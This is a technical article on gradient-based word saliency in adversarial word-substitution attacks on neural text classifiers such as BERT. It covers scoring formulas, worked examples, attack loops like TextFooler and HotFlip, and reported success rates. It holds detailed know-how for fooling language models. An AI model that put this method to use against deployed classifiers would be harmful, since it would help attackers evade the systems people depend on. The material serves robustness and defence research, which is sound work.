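# Gradient-based word saliency for choosing which words to change in attacks on neural language models

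## Word substitution attacks and the choice of position

Gradient-based word saliency estimates which words in a text matter most to a neural language model's output. It uses the gradient to score every word after a single backward pass through the network. Researchers use these scores to explain what a model does, and also to attack it by changing the highest-scoring words first.

In a word substitution attack, the attacker takes a text that a model classifies correctly and swaps a few words for near-synonyms, so that the model misclassifies it while a human reader sees the same meaning. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the victim model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example in which a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence.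 Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the classifier rate the sentence as negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. A person can guess which word to change first in a five-word sentence, but guessing is much harder in a two-hundred-word review, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing.

Besides word-level attacks, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks on single characters and on whole sentences. But spell-checkers catch most misspellings, and rewritten sentences often change the original meaning or fail to fool the model. For these reasons, *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector for adversarial texts, treats word-level attacks as the main practical threat.

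### From words to a loss

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. In the base version of BERT, this vector has 768 entries. The rest of the network turns the sequence of vectors into a probability for each class, such as 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative".

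The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those probabilities are, given the true label. For classifiers it is usually −log p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. The "Perfect" sentence has a loss of about 0.01. After the swap, the probability of "positive" is below half a percent, so the loss is above 5. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text to raise it.

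The gradient of the loss at a token's embedding lists how fast the loss would change if each number in the embedding increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. The embedding of "Perfect" has 768 numbers, so its gradient is a list of 768 rates. One backward pass computes such a list for every token in the text, which gives 20 lists for a 20-token review. To rank the tokens, an attacker must reduce each list to one score. The rates also describe only very small changes to an embedding, whereas substituting a word replaces the whole embedding.

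### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a paper and software library, divides an attack into four parts, and this division has become the common way to describe attacks. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation, here the replacement source, proposes new words. Constraints rule out unacceptable changes, and a search method picks which of the remaining changes to try and which to keep.

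An attack on a classifier is normally either untargeted or targeted. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an untargeted attack as one that raises the loss for the true label, so that any wrong label counts as success, and a targeted attack as one that lowers the loss for a particular wrong label. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes.

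The parts of a word substitution attack are largely interchangeable. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) points out that the search method does not depend on where the substitutes come from, so any search method can work with any source.

Attacks commonly take replacement words from three sources. One is a set of word embeddings, from which the attacker picks the nearest neighbours of the original word. Ordinary embeddings work poorly for this because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and opposites also occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east", and the neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attacker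 who used these neighbours as replacements could reverse the meaning of a review.

Counter-fitting repairs the vectors after training. With distance d defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, the procedure minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of known antonyms, which pushes them apart;
- max(0, d) for each pair of known synonyms, which pulls them together;
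- max(0, d − d₀) for each pair of old neighbours, where d₀ is their original distance, which keeps the rest of the space roughly in place.

Afterwards the neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The repair is incomplete, though: "British" still has "London" and "BBC" close by.

WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, lists synonyms directly, and these are more carefully chosen but fewer. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that it has no synonym for "pie". They prefer HowNet, a knowledge base that labels more than a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. They allow one word to replace another if some sense of the first has the same sememes as some sense of the second. On a set of film reviews, HowNet supplied about 14 substitutes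 per word, compared with roughly 3.5 from WordNet or from embedding neighbours filtered by a language model. For "pie" it offers "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "chocolate" and dozens more. Zang and colleagues consider the larger number of substitutes an advantage, but replacing "pie" with "ham" may change a sentence's meaning, and looser substitutes make an attack easier.

Constraints are meant to limit that looseness. The usual ones require the substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and the whole text to stay close to the original in meaning. To check meaning, the attacker uses a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector and rejects any candidate whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) combines both checks in TextFooler, probably the best-known attack of this type. TextFooler takes up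 to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and filters them by part of speech and then by sentence similarity.

These filters miss many substitutions that change the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". They used human judgments to set the minimum similarity needed to preserve meaning, which was 0.9 for word embeddings and 0.98 for sentences. With those thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Removing only the word-similarity threshold raised the IMDB figure to 87.1%.

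An attack's success rate reflects its constraints at least as much as its search method. The TextFooler paper reported better results than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%), though it queried the victim model about forty times as often. The source of replacement words also matters. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same greedy search against BERT on short film reviews. It succeeded on 20.6% of them with counter-fitted neighbours, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet, though the similarity checks differed somewhat between the three. A fair comparison of two ways to rank words therefore has to use the same replacement source and constraints for both.

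### Why an attacker cannot try everything

The search space is the set of all changed texts that the replacement source and the constraints allow. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, the attacker has T + 1 options at each position, including keeping the original word. This gives (T + 1)^W − 1 changed texts, excluding the original.

Even for a 20-word review with 5 substitutes per word, the formula gives 6^20 − 1 = 3,656,158,440,062,975 texts. Testing them all would take about 116,000 years at a thousand runs of the victim model per second. For a 152-word review, the count has 119 digits. Strict constraints can shrink the space a great deal, especially for short texts, but an attacker can generally test only a tiny fraction of it.

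### The basic loop

The most common shortcut is to rank the words once and then try changing them in that order. Eight of the sixteen published attacks that TextAttack reimplements search this way, and *destroR* (2025) applies the same method to Bangla models.

1. Give every word in the original text a score that estimates how much the victim's answer depends on it.
2. Sort the positions by score, highest first, and leave out stop words such as "the" and "when".
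3. Go to the highest position not yet visited. Fetch the substitutes for the word there and discard those that break a constraint.
4. Run the victim on the text with each remaining substitute, and keep the one that takes the most probability away from the true class.
5. If the answer is now wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the changed text. If no positions are left, the attack has failed.

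TextFooler refines step 4. If several substitutes would each change the answer, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original. For the 20-word review above, steps 3 to 5 need at most 20 × 5 = 100 runs of the victim, plus whatever the scoring requires. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the search space grows exponentially.

The loop chooses which position to change in steps 1 and 2, then which replacement to put there in steps 3 and 4. Plain gradient saliency informs only the choice of position, which the loop makes before any substitutes are evaluated. The top-ranked position can therefore be useless, as it is when "pie" ranks first and the substitutes come from WordNet. The ranking is also based on the original text, and the loop does not update it as the words around each position change.

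The order in which an attacker tries positions matters, even if the attacker could eventually reach all of them. With a good order, the attacker finds the damaging changes early and leaves the other words untouched. Order also matters because of the sentence-similarity constraint. Each replacement tends to move the text further from the original, so an attacker who starts with unimportant words may reach the similarity limit before getting to the word that would have changed the model's answer.

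### Access, measures and test sets

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which an attacker has only in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a probability for each class or only the winning label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, note that most commercial services return no probabilities, so the label-only case is more realistic. Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for a black-box attacker who does see probabilities, and remarked that selecting important words would be trivial with gradients. Experiments that compare rankings can test this strong claim.

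The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changes the model's answer as intended. Some papers instead report the model's accuracy before and after the attack. If the attacker leaves already misclassified texts alone, the success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a drop of 74.5 percentage points and a success rate of 86.6%.

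A query is one run of the victim model on a candidate text. Queries cost money on a commercial service, and sending many nearly identical inputs may reveal the attacker. TextFooler needed 166 queries per text in the same experiment.

The share of words changed is the number of positions where the original and adversarial texts differ, divided by the length of the text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) averages this share over the test set, as most papers do. TextFooler's average was 16.7%, or about three words in a 20-word review.

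The same few test sets keep coming back. The average lengths below are those that Jin and colleagues give.

- Movie Reviews (MR): single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, 20 words on average.
- IMDB: full-length film reviews with the same two labels, 215 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews of businesses, positive or negative, 152 words.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences derived from image captions. The model must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The average length is 8 words, and attackers often change only the second sentence.

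These attacks usually target an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, or BERT, a transformer first trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to each task. BERT's base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Both models are small and old by present standards, yet Singh and colleagues still attack them in 2026. Larger models are also vulnerable to word substitution. With 50 queries per review and access only to the model's labels, Guo and colleagues changed the answer of a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 71.7% of Movie Reviews texts, but the attack altered about a fifth of the words.

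## Turning a gradient into a score for each word

One backward pass gives the attacker a list of rates for each token, but the basic loop needs a single score for each word. Researchers have used several formulas to convert the list into a score, and these formulas can rank different words first.

### Why a large gradient marks a word worth changing

Take one word with embedding e. Let g be the gradient of the loss L at e, and let d be the change the attacker makes to the embedding while the rest of the text stays fixed. Then

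L(e + d) ≈ L(e) + g · d

The dot product g · d multiplies each rate by the change in the matching entry and adds up the results. This is the first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss around e. It treats the loss as linear, an approximation that is accurate when d is very short and less reliable as d grows.

An attacker who already had a substitute in mind would know d and could read off an estimate at once. In the basic loop, however, the ranking comes before the substitutes. The norm of the gradient, meaning its length, gets round this problem. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

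|g · d| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖

with equality when d points along g or directly against it. A small move of length r can therefore change the loss by at most about r‖g‖, whatever its direction. If a word's gradient is close to zero, no small move of its embedding matters much. If the gradient is long, some small move does matter, and the attacker has a reason to look there first. The inequality gives only an upper limit, though. It does not guarantee that any real word lies in the harmful direction, and even a near-synonym may be a long way from e.

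The idea came from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the same expansion to a network's score for a class and ranked pixels by the size of the derivative. Pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the expansion to word embeddings, using the absolute value of each derivative to measure how sensitive the decision is to one dimension. Both methods were meant to explain networks rather than attack them.

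In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a different argument to link saliency to attacks. If an attacker could move embeddings freely and took one gradient step, shifting every embedding by the same multiple of its own gradient, the words with the largest gradients would move furthest. They acknowledge that this argument treats embeddings as continuous, although a real word substitution jumps from one embedding to another.

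Shen and colleagues differentiate the probability p of the class instead of the loss. This doesn't change a ranking by magnitude. The loss is −log p, so its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, a factor that is the same for every word in the text.

### The formulas

The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …). It is the norm in the inequality above, and Roth and colleagues describe it as the common way to rank tokens by gradient.

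The L1 norm adds up the absolute values instead: |g₁| + |g₂| + …. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use it in A2T, an attack they designed to be fast enough to run during training. The L1 norm measures how much the loss can rise under a different constraint, where each entry of the embedding may shift by at most ε. To raise the loss the most, the attacker shifts every entry by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then rises by about ε times the L1 norm. In attacks on image classifiers, this step is called the fast gradient sign method.

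The L1 and L2 norms can rank words differently, because the L1 norm gives relatively higher scores to gradients spread over many entries. A gradient with one entry of 1 and 767 zeros has an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 1. A gradient with 768 entries of 0.03 has a smaller L2 norm, 0.83, but a larger L1 norm, 23.

Neither norm uses the embedding itself. Gradient times embedding does, and it comes from the expansion by choosing one particular change. If the attacker replaces the embedding with zeros, then d = −e, and

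L(0) ≈ L(e) − g · e

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding e, then −g · e estimates how much the loss would rise if the embedding were set to zero. This is close to deleting the word, but deletion also shortens the text and shifts everything after it. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the product to combine the scores for separate dimensions into one score per word, and credits the scheme to work from 2014. Unlike the norms, the product has a sign. A positive g · e means that erasing the word should lower the loss, while an attacker wants to raise it.

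The gradient can also be taken one step earlier, at the one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for the present word and a 0 in the slot for every other vocabulary entry. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding, so by the chain rule the gradient at the slot for any word v is g · e_v, where e_v is the embedding of v. For the present word, this is the gradient times embedding score. The other slots give the same product for absent words. Subtracting the present word's value from another word's value estimates the effect of swapping in that other word, and the HotFlip attack uses this estimate to rank replacements.

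All of these scores use the gradient at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which collect gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For text, the baseline can be a zero embedding. For a model output F, the score of input entry i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and a word's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding.

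A model with a single input number shows why the path matters. Let F(x) equal 2x until x reaches ½ and stay at 1 after that. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, so any score based on the gradient there is 0, even though moving x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Along the path from 0 to 1, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1. Multiplying that average by the distance, which is also 1, gives the change in output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the general result that the scores of all the entries add up to F(x) − F(x′).

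A program has to approximate the integral with a sum, which requires computing the gradient repeatedly. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the true value.

Shen and colleagues define a variant that shrinks only one word's embedding to zero and leaves the other words' embeddings unchanged. If the integral is exact, the scores for the entries of that word's embedding add up to the probability with the word present minus the probability with its embedding set to zero. An attacker could get that difference from one extra forward pass per word, without any gradients.

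### A worked example

In this example, a classifier correctly rates the review "The film was truly superb" as positive. The embeddings have two entries instead of 768 to keep the arithmetic short. The attacker skips "the" and "was" because they are stop words. The table gives invented embeddings and loss gradients for the other three words, and the scores calculated from them.

| Word | Embedding e | Gradient g | L1 norm | L2 norm | g · e |
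|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (0.5, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| truly | (1, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| superb | (1, 1) | (0.9, −1.2) | 2.1 | 1.50 | −0.30 |

For "superb", the L1 norm is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1, the L2 norm is √(0.81 + 1.44) = 1.5, and the product is 0.9 × 1 + (−1.2) × 1 = −0.3. For "truly", the product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Both norms put "superb" first, then "truly", then "film". The magnitude of the product puts "truly" first, with 0.7 against 0.3. The gradient of "superb" is long, but it is almost perpendicular to the word's embedding, so shrinking the embedding to zero moves it in a direction that hardly affects the loss.

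Ranking by magnitude is misleading for an attacker here. The product for "truly" is positive, so erasing the word should lower the loss by about 0.7 and make the classifier more confident in the right answer. Erasing "superb" should raise the loss by about 0.3. Ranking by −g · e, with the sign kept, puts "superb" first, "film" second, and "truly", which had the largest magnitude, last.

Substituting a word moves its embedding to that of another word rather than to zero. Suppose one substitute for "superb" has the embedding (1.5, 0.5). The change d is (0.5, −0.5), and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.05, close to the maximum for a move of this length, 1.5 × 0.71 ≈ 1.06. For "truly", no move of the same length could raise the loss by more than about 0.45, so ranking by the norm correctly puts "superb" first. But a different substitute at (0.5, 1.5), exactly as far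 away, would lower the loss by 1.05. The norm is the same for both substitutes, so the attacker cannot use it to choose between them or to determine whether the vocabulary contains the useful one.

Averaging the entries of the gradient is riskier than taking a norm. Shen and colleagues average them for their plain gradient score, then take the absolute value. In the example, the averages are 0.05 for "film", 0.4 for "truly" and −0.15 for "superb", so "truly" again scores highest. "Superb" scores lower because its two large rates have opposite signs and mostly cancel, even though an attacker could exploit either one.

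### Words in several pieces

When a model splits a word into several tokens, each token has its own gradient. The attacker replaces whole words, so it must combine the tokens' scores into one. Yoo and colleagues averaged them in their benchmark of search methods, as do Yoo and Qi in A2T. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which presents a detector of adversarial texts, instead adds up the tokens' L2 norms so that words with a complex structure contribute in proportion.

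Averaging the gradient norms of a word's pieces can rank the words differently from adding them. Suppose a word has two pieces with norms of 1.2 and 0.4, and its neighbour is a single token with a norm of 1.0. The split word scores 0.8 and ranks second if we average, but scores 1.6 and ranks first if we add.

For a word split into several pieces, the first-order argument favours adding the pieces' gradient norms over averaging them. Replacing the word changes the embeddings of all its pieces at once, and to first order their effects on the loss add up. If each embedding can move by a length r, the first-order change in the loss is at most r times the sum of the norms. Averaging divides this limit by the number of pieces, which ranks long and unusual words lower. Even the sum is only a rough guide, because the substitute may split into a different number of pieces, in which case the old and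 new embeddings don't match one to one.

Averaging the pieces' gradient vectors and then taking the norm can give a different score from averaging their norms, because the vectors can cancel. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, while their norms average to 1. Yoo and Qi write only that they average over the pieces, which could mean either procedure.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* also uses a different label. An attacker computes the loss for the true label, but a detector does not know the true label, so it uses the one the model predicts. The two labels are the same for any text the model classifies correctly, and those are the texts an attacker wants to change.

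### What the scores cost

Every score except integrated gradients needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A longer text makes each pass slower but does not add passes. The norms and products calculated afterwards add little computation.

TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which takes one forward pass for each word plus one for the original text. An IMDB review of average length, 215 words, therefore needs 216 forward passes before the attacker tries any substitutes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so ranking the words by gradient, which needs one pass of each kind, takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

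The attack as a whole speeds up less than the ranking step, because a faster ranking doesn't speed up the rest of the loop. Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, first with its deletion ranking and then with a gradient ranking. The total time fell from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds, or from about 17 to 9 seconds per review.

Integrated gradients lose most of this advantage because they take 20 to 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. They need more computation than deletion on a 20-word review, and less on a 215-word review only if a fairly small number of steps is enough.

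### The first gradient attacks on text

The earliest of these attacks used gradients mainly to choose the replacement. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They computed the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For a given word, the signs of the Jacobian's entries give the direction in which to change each of the embedding's 128 numbers to weaken the current class. Since the changed embedding rarely matches a real word, they searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose embedding differed from the original in the way that best matched those signs.

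The algorithm includes a step to select a word in the sequence, but no ranking to decide which one. The attack still fooled the model on all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. This success reflects how freely words could be replaced, because Papernot and colleagues imposed no constraint on meaning or grammar. In one review, the attack changed the opening "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

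In a second experiment in the same paper, Papernot and colleagues did choose positions by gradient. The network in this experiment maps one sequence of numbers to another. To alter a particular output step, they picked the input steps with large Jacobian values for that step and small values for the other output steps. They showed this on made-up sequences of ten steps and left a fuller measurement for later.

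Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, brought the gradient into the choice of position for real text. Their main victim was a network that reads text character by character and sorts short encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes, such as Film and Company. They located the important parts of a text in these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the one-hot vector of every character.
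2. Mark the 50 characters whose vectors contain the largest gradient magnitudes as hot characters.
3. Mark every word with at least three hot characters as a hot word.
4. Join neighbouring hot words into hot phrases, and treat a hot word without a hot neighbour as a phrase of its own.

For a second victim model, which reads whole words, Liang and colleagues directly selected the word vectors with the largest gradient magnitudes. They used the hot phrases in a text to decide where to insert, misspell or remove something. To decide what to insert, they ran the same procedure on the training texts and collected the most frequent hot phrases of each class. In one text about a television series, "seven-part British television series" was a hot phrase. Removing the word "British" cut the model's confidence in the class Film from 95.5% to 60.5%.

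One of Liang and colleagues' misspellings also shows how rough the first-order estimate can be. Changing "film" to "flim" in a text about a film swaps two characters, and they list the gradients at the four slots this affects. Adding these with the right signs gives a predicted rise of about 0.07 in the loss for Film. The model actually went from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company, so the loss rose by at least 4.6. The estimate had the right direction but was too small by a factor of more than 60. A ranking of words can still be correct if such errors affect all words about equally.

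Liang and colleagues made their examples partly by hand, at about 15 minutes each, and their main table covers only 26 of them. Their work therefore shows that hot phrases can guide a partly manual attack, but it gives no success rate to compare with those of automatic attacks. They also located important words without gradients, by blanking out one word at a time, and about 80% of the frequent phrases found by the two methods were the same. The gradient method was slightly slower in their implementation, taking 116 hours to find the frequent phrases of all 14 classes, compared with 107 hours without gradients.

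The first attack close to the basic loop came a few months later, in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017). Samanta and Mehta define a word's contribution as the drop in the probability of the correct class when they delete the word. Computing this for every word of a long text takes too long, so they approximate it by −∇J, the negative gradient of the loss J at that word. They then change the words one at a time, in descending order of this score, until the label flips.

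Samanta and Mehta's classifier takes word counts as input, so each word has one input number instead of an embedding. The gradient for a word is a single number, so no norm is needed. Deleting one occurrence lowers the count by 1, so d = −1 and the expansion gives a rise in the loss of −∇J, which is their score. Roth and colleagues list this attack among those that rank words by the magnitude of the gradient, but the formula keeps the sign. A word that is evidence against the correct class therefore goes to the bottom of the list, whereas a ranking by magnitude could put it at the top.

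On IMDB reviews, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. Much of the drop came from including replacement words typical of the opposite class for films of the same genre. When the replacements were limited to synonyms and typing errors that form real words, accuracy fell only to 57.31%. The replacements could be crude: in one positive review, "a real winner" became "a real whiner". Samanta and Mehta did not test the same replacements while changing words in a different order, so their results cannot be used to isolate the gradient ranking's contribution.

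### Mixing in attention

Later researchers have tried to improve the score by combining it with other signals from inside the model. Transformers such as BERT compute attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token at each layer. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, add these weights to the gradient score in an attack they call SASSP. For word i, the combined score is

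cᵢ = α sᵢ + β aᵢ

where sᵢ is the norm of the loss gradient, aᵢ is the word's attention weight averaged over all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), and α and β are adjustable weights. The attack selects every word whose score is at least γ times the highest score in the text. With β = 0, α = 1 and γ = 0.4, the L2 norms in the worked example would give a threshold of 0.6, and the attack would select "superb" and "truly". A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, then proposes the substitutes.

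The definition doesn't specify whether aᵢ measures the attention a word gives or receives. Only attention received makes sense for ranking words, because the weights each token gives out always add up to 1. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which uses attention as a separate score, explicitly sums the attention flowing to each token.

The two terms also scale differently with the model's confidence. In a two-class model, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. All else being equal, gradient norms are a hundred times smaller at p = 0.996 than at p = 0.6, while attention weights have no such factor. With fixed α and β, attention would therefore dominate the ranking on texts the model is sure about. Waghela and colleagues recommend tuning α and β by cross-validation but report no values and describe no rescaling.

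They compare SASSP with CLARE, an earlier attack that also uses a masked language model, on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The datasets are Yelp, AG News (news articles in four categories), MNLI (classifying how two sentences relate), and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

| Dataset | Success rate, CLARE | Success rate, SASSP | Words changed, CLARE | Words changed, SASSP |
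|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7% | 82.6% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| AG News | 79.1% | 83.4% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| MNLI | 88.1% | 93.6% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| QNLI | 83.8% | 93.2% | 11.8% | 5.8% |

SASSP succeeds more often than CLARE on every dataset and changes fewer words. But the two attacks differ in their similarity checks as well as in how they choose words, and Waghela and colleagues never run SASSP without the attention term. Stricter checks normally make an attack less successful, so the gains might still be evidence of a better choice of words if the comparison were otherwise sound.

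*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE for attackers with no access to gradients. CLARE scores each possible edit by the probability the victim model assigns to the correct class after the edit. Waghela and colleagues nevertheless describe it as selecting words by gradient saliency, and present attention as the remedy for the shortcomings of gradients. Beating CLARE is therefore not evidence that attention improves on gradient saliency.

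The baseline figures are also suspect. All five measures that Waghela and colleagues report for CLARE on both Yelp and AG News match those in Li and colleagues' paper to the last digit, which suggests that they copied the figures instead of running the attack again. Li and colleagues attacked a classifier built on BERT, whereas Waghela and colleagues name a smaller version of RoBERTa, a related model, as their victim on Yelp. If the figures were copied, the two columns may come from attacks on different models and different texts. A convincing test would be to run the same attack on the same victim twice, once with β set to zero.

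## Scoring a position and its replacement together

Ranking words by gradient norm can put "superb" first even if none of the available synonyms would increase the model's loss. The attacker can avoid this by finding the substitutes first. Each swap then moves one embedding by a known vector, and a first-order expansion of the loss estimates the effect of each swap separately. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used these estimates to build an attack, originally to change single characters.

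### How HotFlip picks a swap

1. Run the victim model forward on the text and then backward, which gives the gradient g at every position.
2. For each position and each token allowed there, compute (new embedding − old embedding) · g. This pair score estimates how much the loss would rise if the attacker made that swap and no other.
3. Make the swap with the highest score.
4. If the answer is still right and the budget allows another change, return to step 1 with the changed text.

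Step 2 produces a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A 20-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens give 600,000 estimates from one forward and one backward pass. The highest entry gives both the position and the replacement, so the attacker doesn't need to rank the words separately. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the method to generate sentences outside a classifier's usual subject matter, writes the word-level version as a single maximisation over positions and replacements. It allows a replacement only if it has a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech.

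HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, scores each pair of position and replacement character as the gradient at the new character's one-hot slot minus the gradient at the old character's, and it uses the same arithmetic for insertions and deletions. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so it counts as a flip at every place from the insertion to the end of the word. HotFlip adds the estimates for all N flips and divides by √(2N), the Euclidean length of the combined change vector, so that an edit doesn't score highly merely because it involves many flips.

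To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising partly changed texts instead of only one. With a budget of r changes, this takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the victim on every possible change would take b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character news item, an alphabet of 70 characters, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes instead of 2.8 million forward passes.

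### The example again

For the review "The film was truly superb", suppose the replacement source offers one synonym for each of the three words. The gradients are from the earlier example. The limit in the table is the largest first-order gain that any move of the same length could produce.

| Swap | Displacement d | Gradient g | Limit ‖g‖ ‖d‖ | Estimated gain g · d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → excellent | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.9, −1.2) | 0.75 | 0 |
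| truly → really | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| film → movie | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For "superb", the sum is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, because the move to "excellent" is perpendicular to the gradient. The move from "truly" to "really" is almost in the direction of its gradient and scores 0.40 out of a possible 0.45. "Truly" therefore ranks first by pair score, although "superb" ranked first by norm because its gradient is the longest of the three.

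This choice depends on the available synonyms. If the replacement source also contained the substitute at (1.5, 0.5) from the earlier example, which has an estimated gain of 1.05, "superb" would rank first again. Unlike a norm ranking, which depends only on the victim model and the text, a pair ranking also depends on the replacement source. An attacker who switches from WordNet to HowNet can reuse the gradients but has to recompute the scores.

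A word that supports the wrong answer can still be a good one to replace. "Truly" came last under the score −g · e because erasing it should lower the loss by 0.7, but swapping it for "really" should raise the loss by 0.4. Both estimates can be right because erasing the word moves its embedding towards zero, while replacing it with "really" moves the embedding in roughly the opposite direction.

At any single position, the old embedding subtracts the same amount from every candidate's score, so an attacker who has already chosen a position can rank the replacements by (new embedding) · g alone. Comparing positions requires the old embedding, because the scores are misleading without it. In the example, leaving it out would score "really" at 1.1, "movie" at 0.07 and "excellent" at −0.3, which happens to preserve the order but greatly exaggerates the gaps.

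### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level network that sorts news items into the four AG News classes. The attack used a beam of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. Each changed word had to be absent from the model's vocabulary, so the attack produced misspellings rather than other real words. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong class. At a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of the changes were flips.

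In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the model's classification of a story about the Soweto township from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. Such changes affected crowd workers much less. They classified 600 texts, half of them altered, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

HotFlip did much more damage than an attacker without gradients who queried the classifier with random character changes. Because that attacker chose both the position and the new character at random, the comparison measures the effect of the pair score as a whole, and we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from choosing the position well.

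The word-level experiment was a brief demonstration on a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The attack did not change stop words or replace a word with another form of itself. With one or two swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly.

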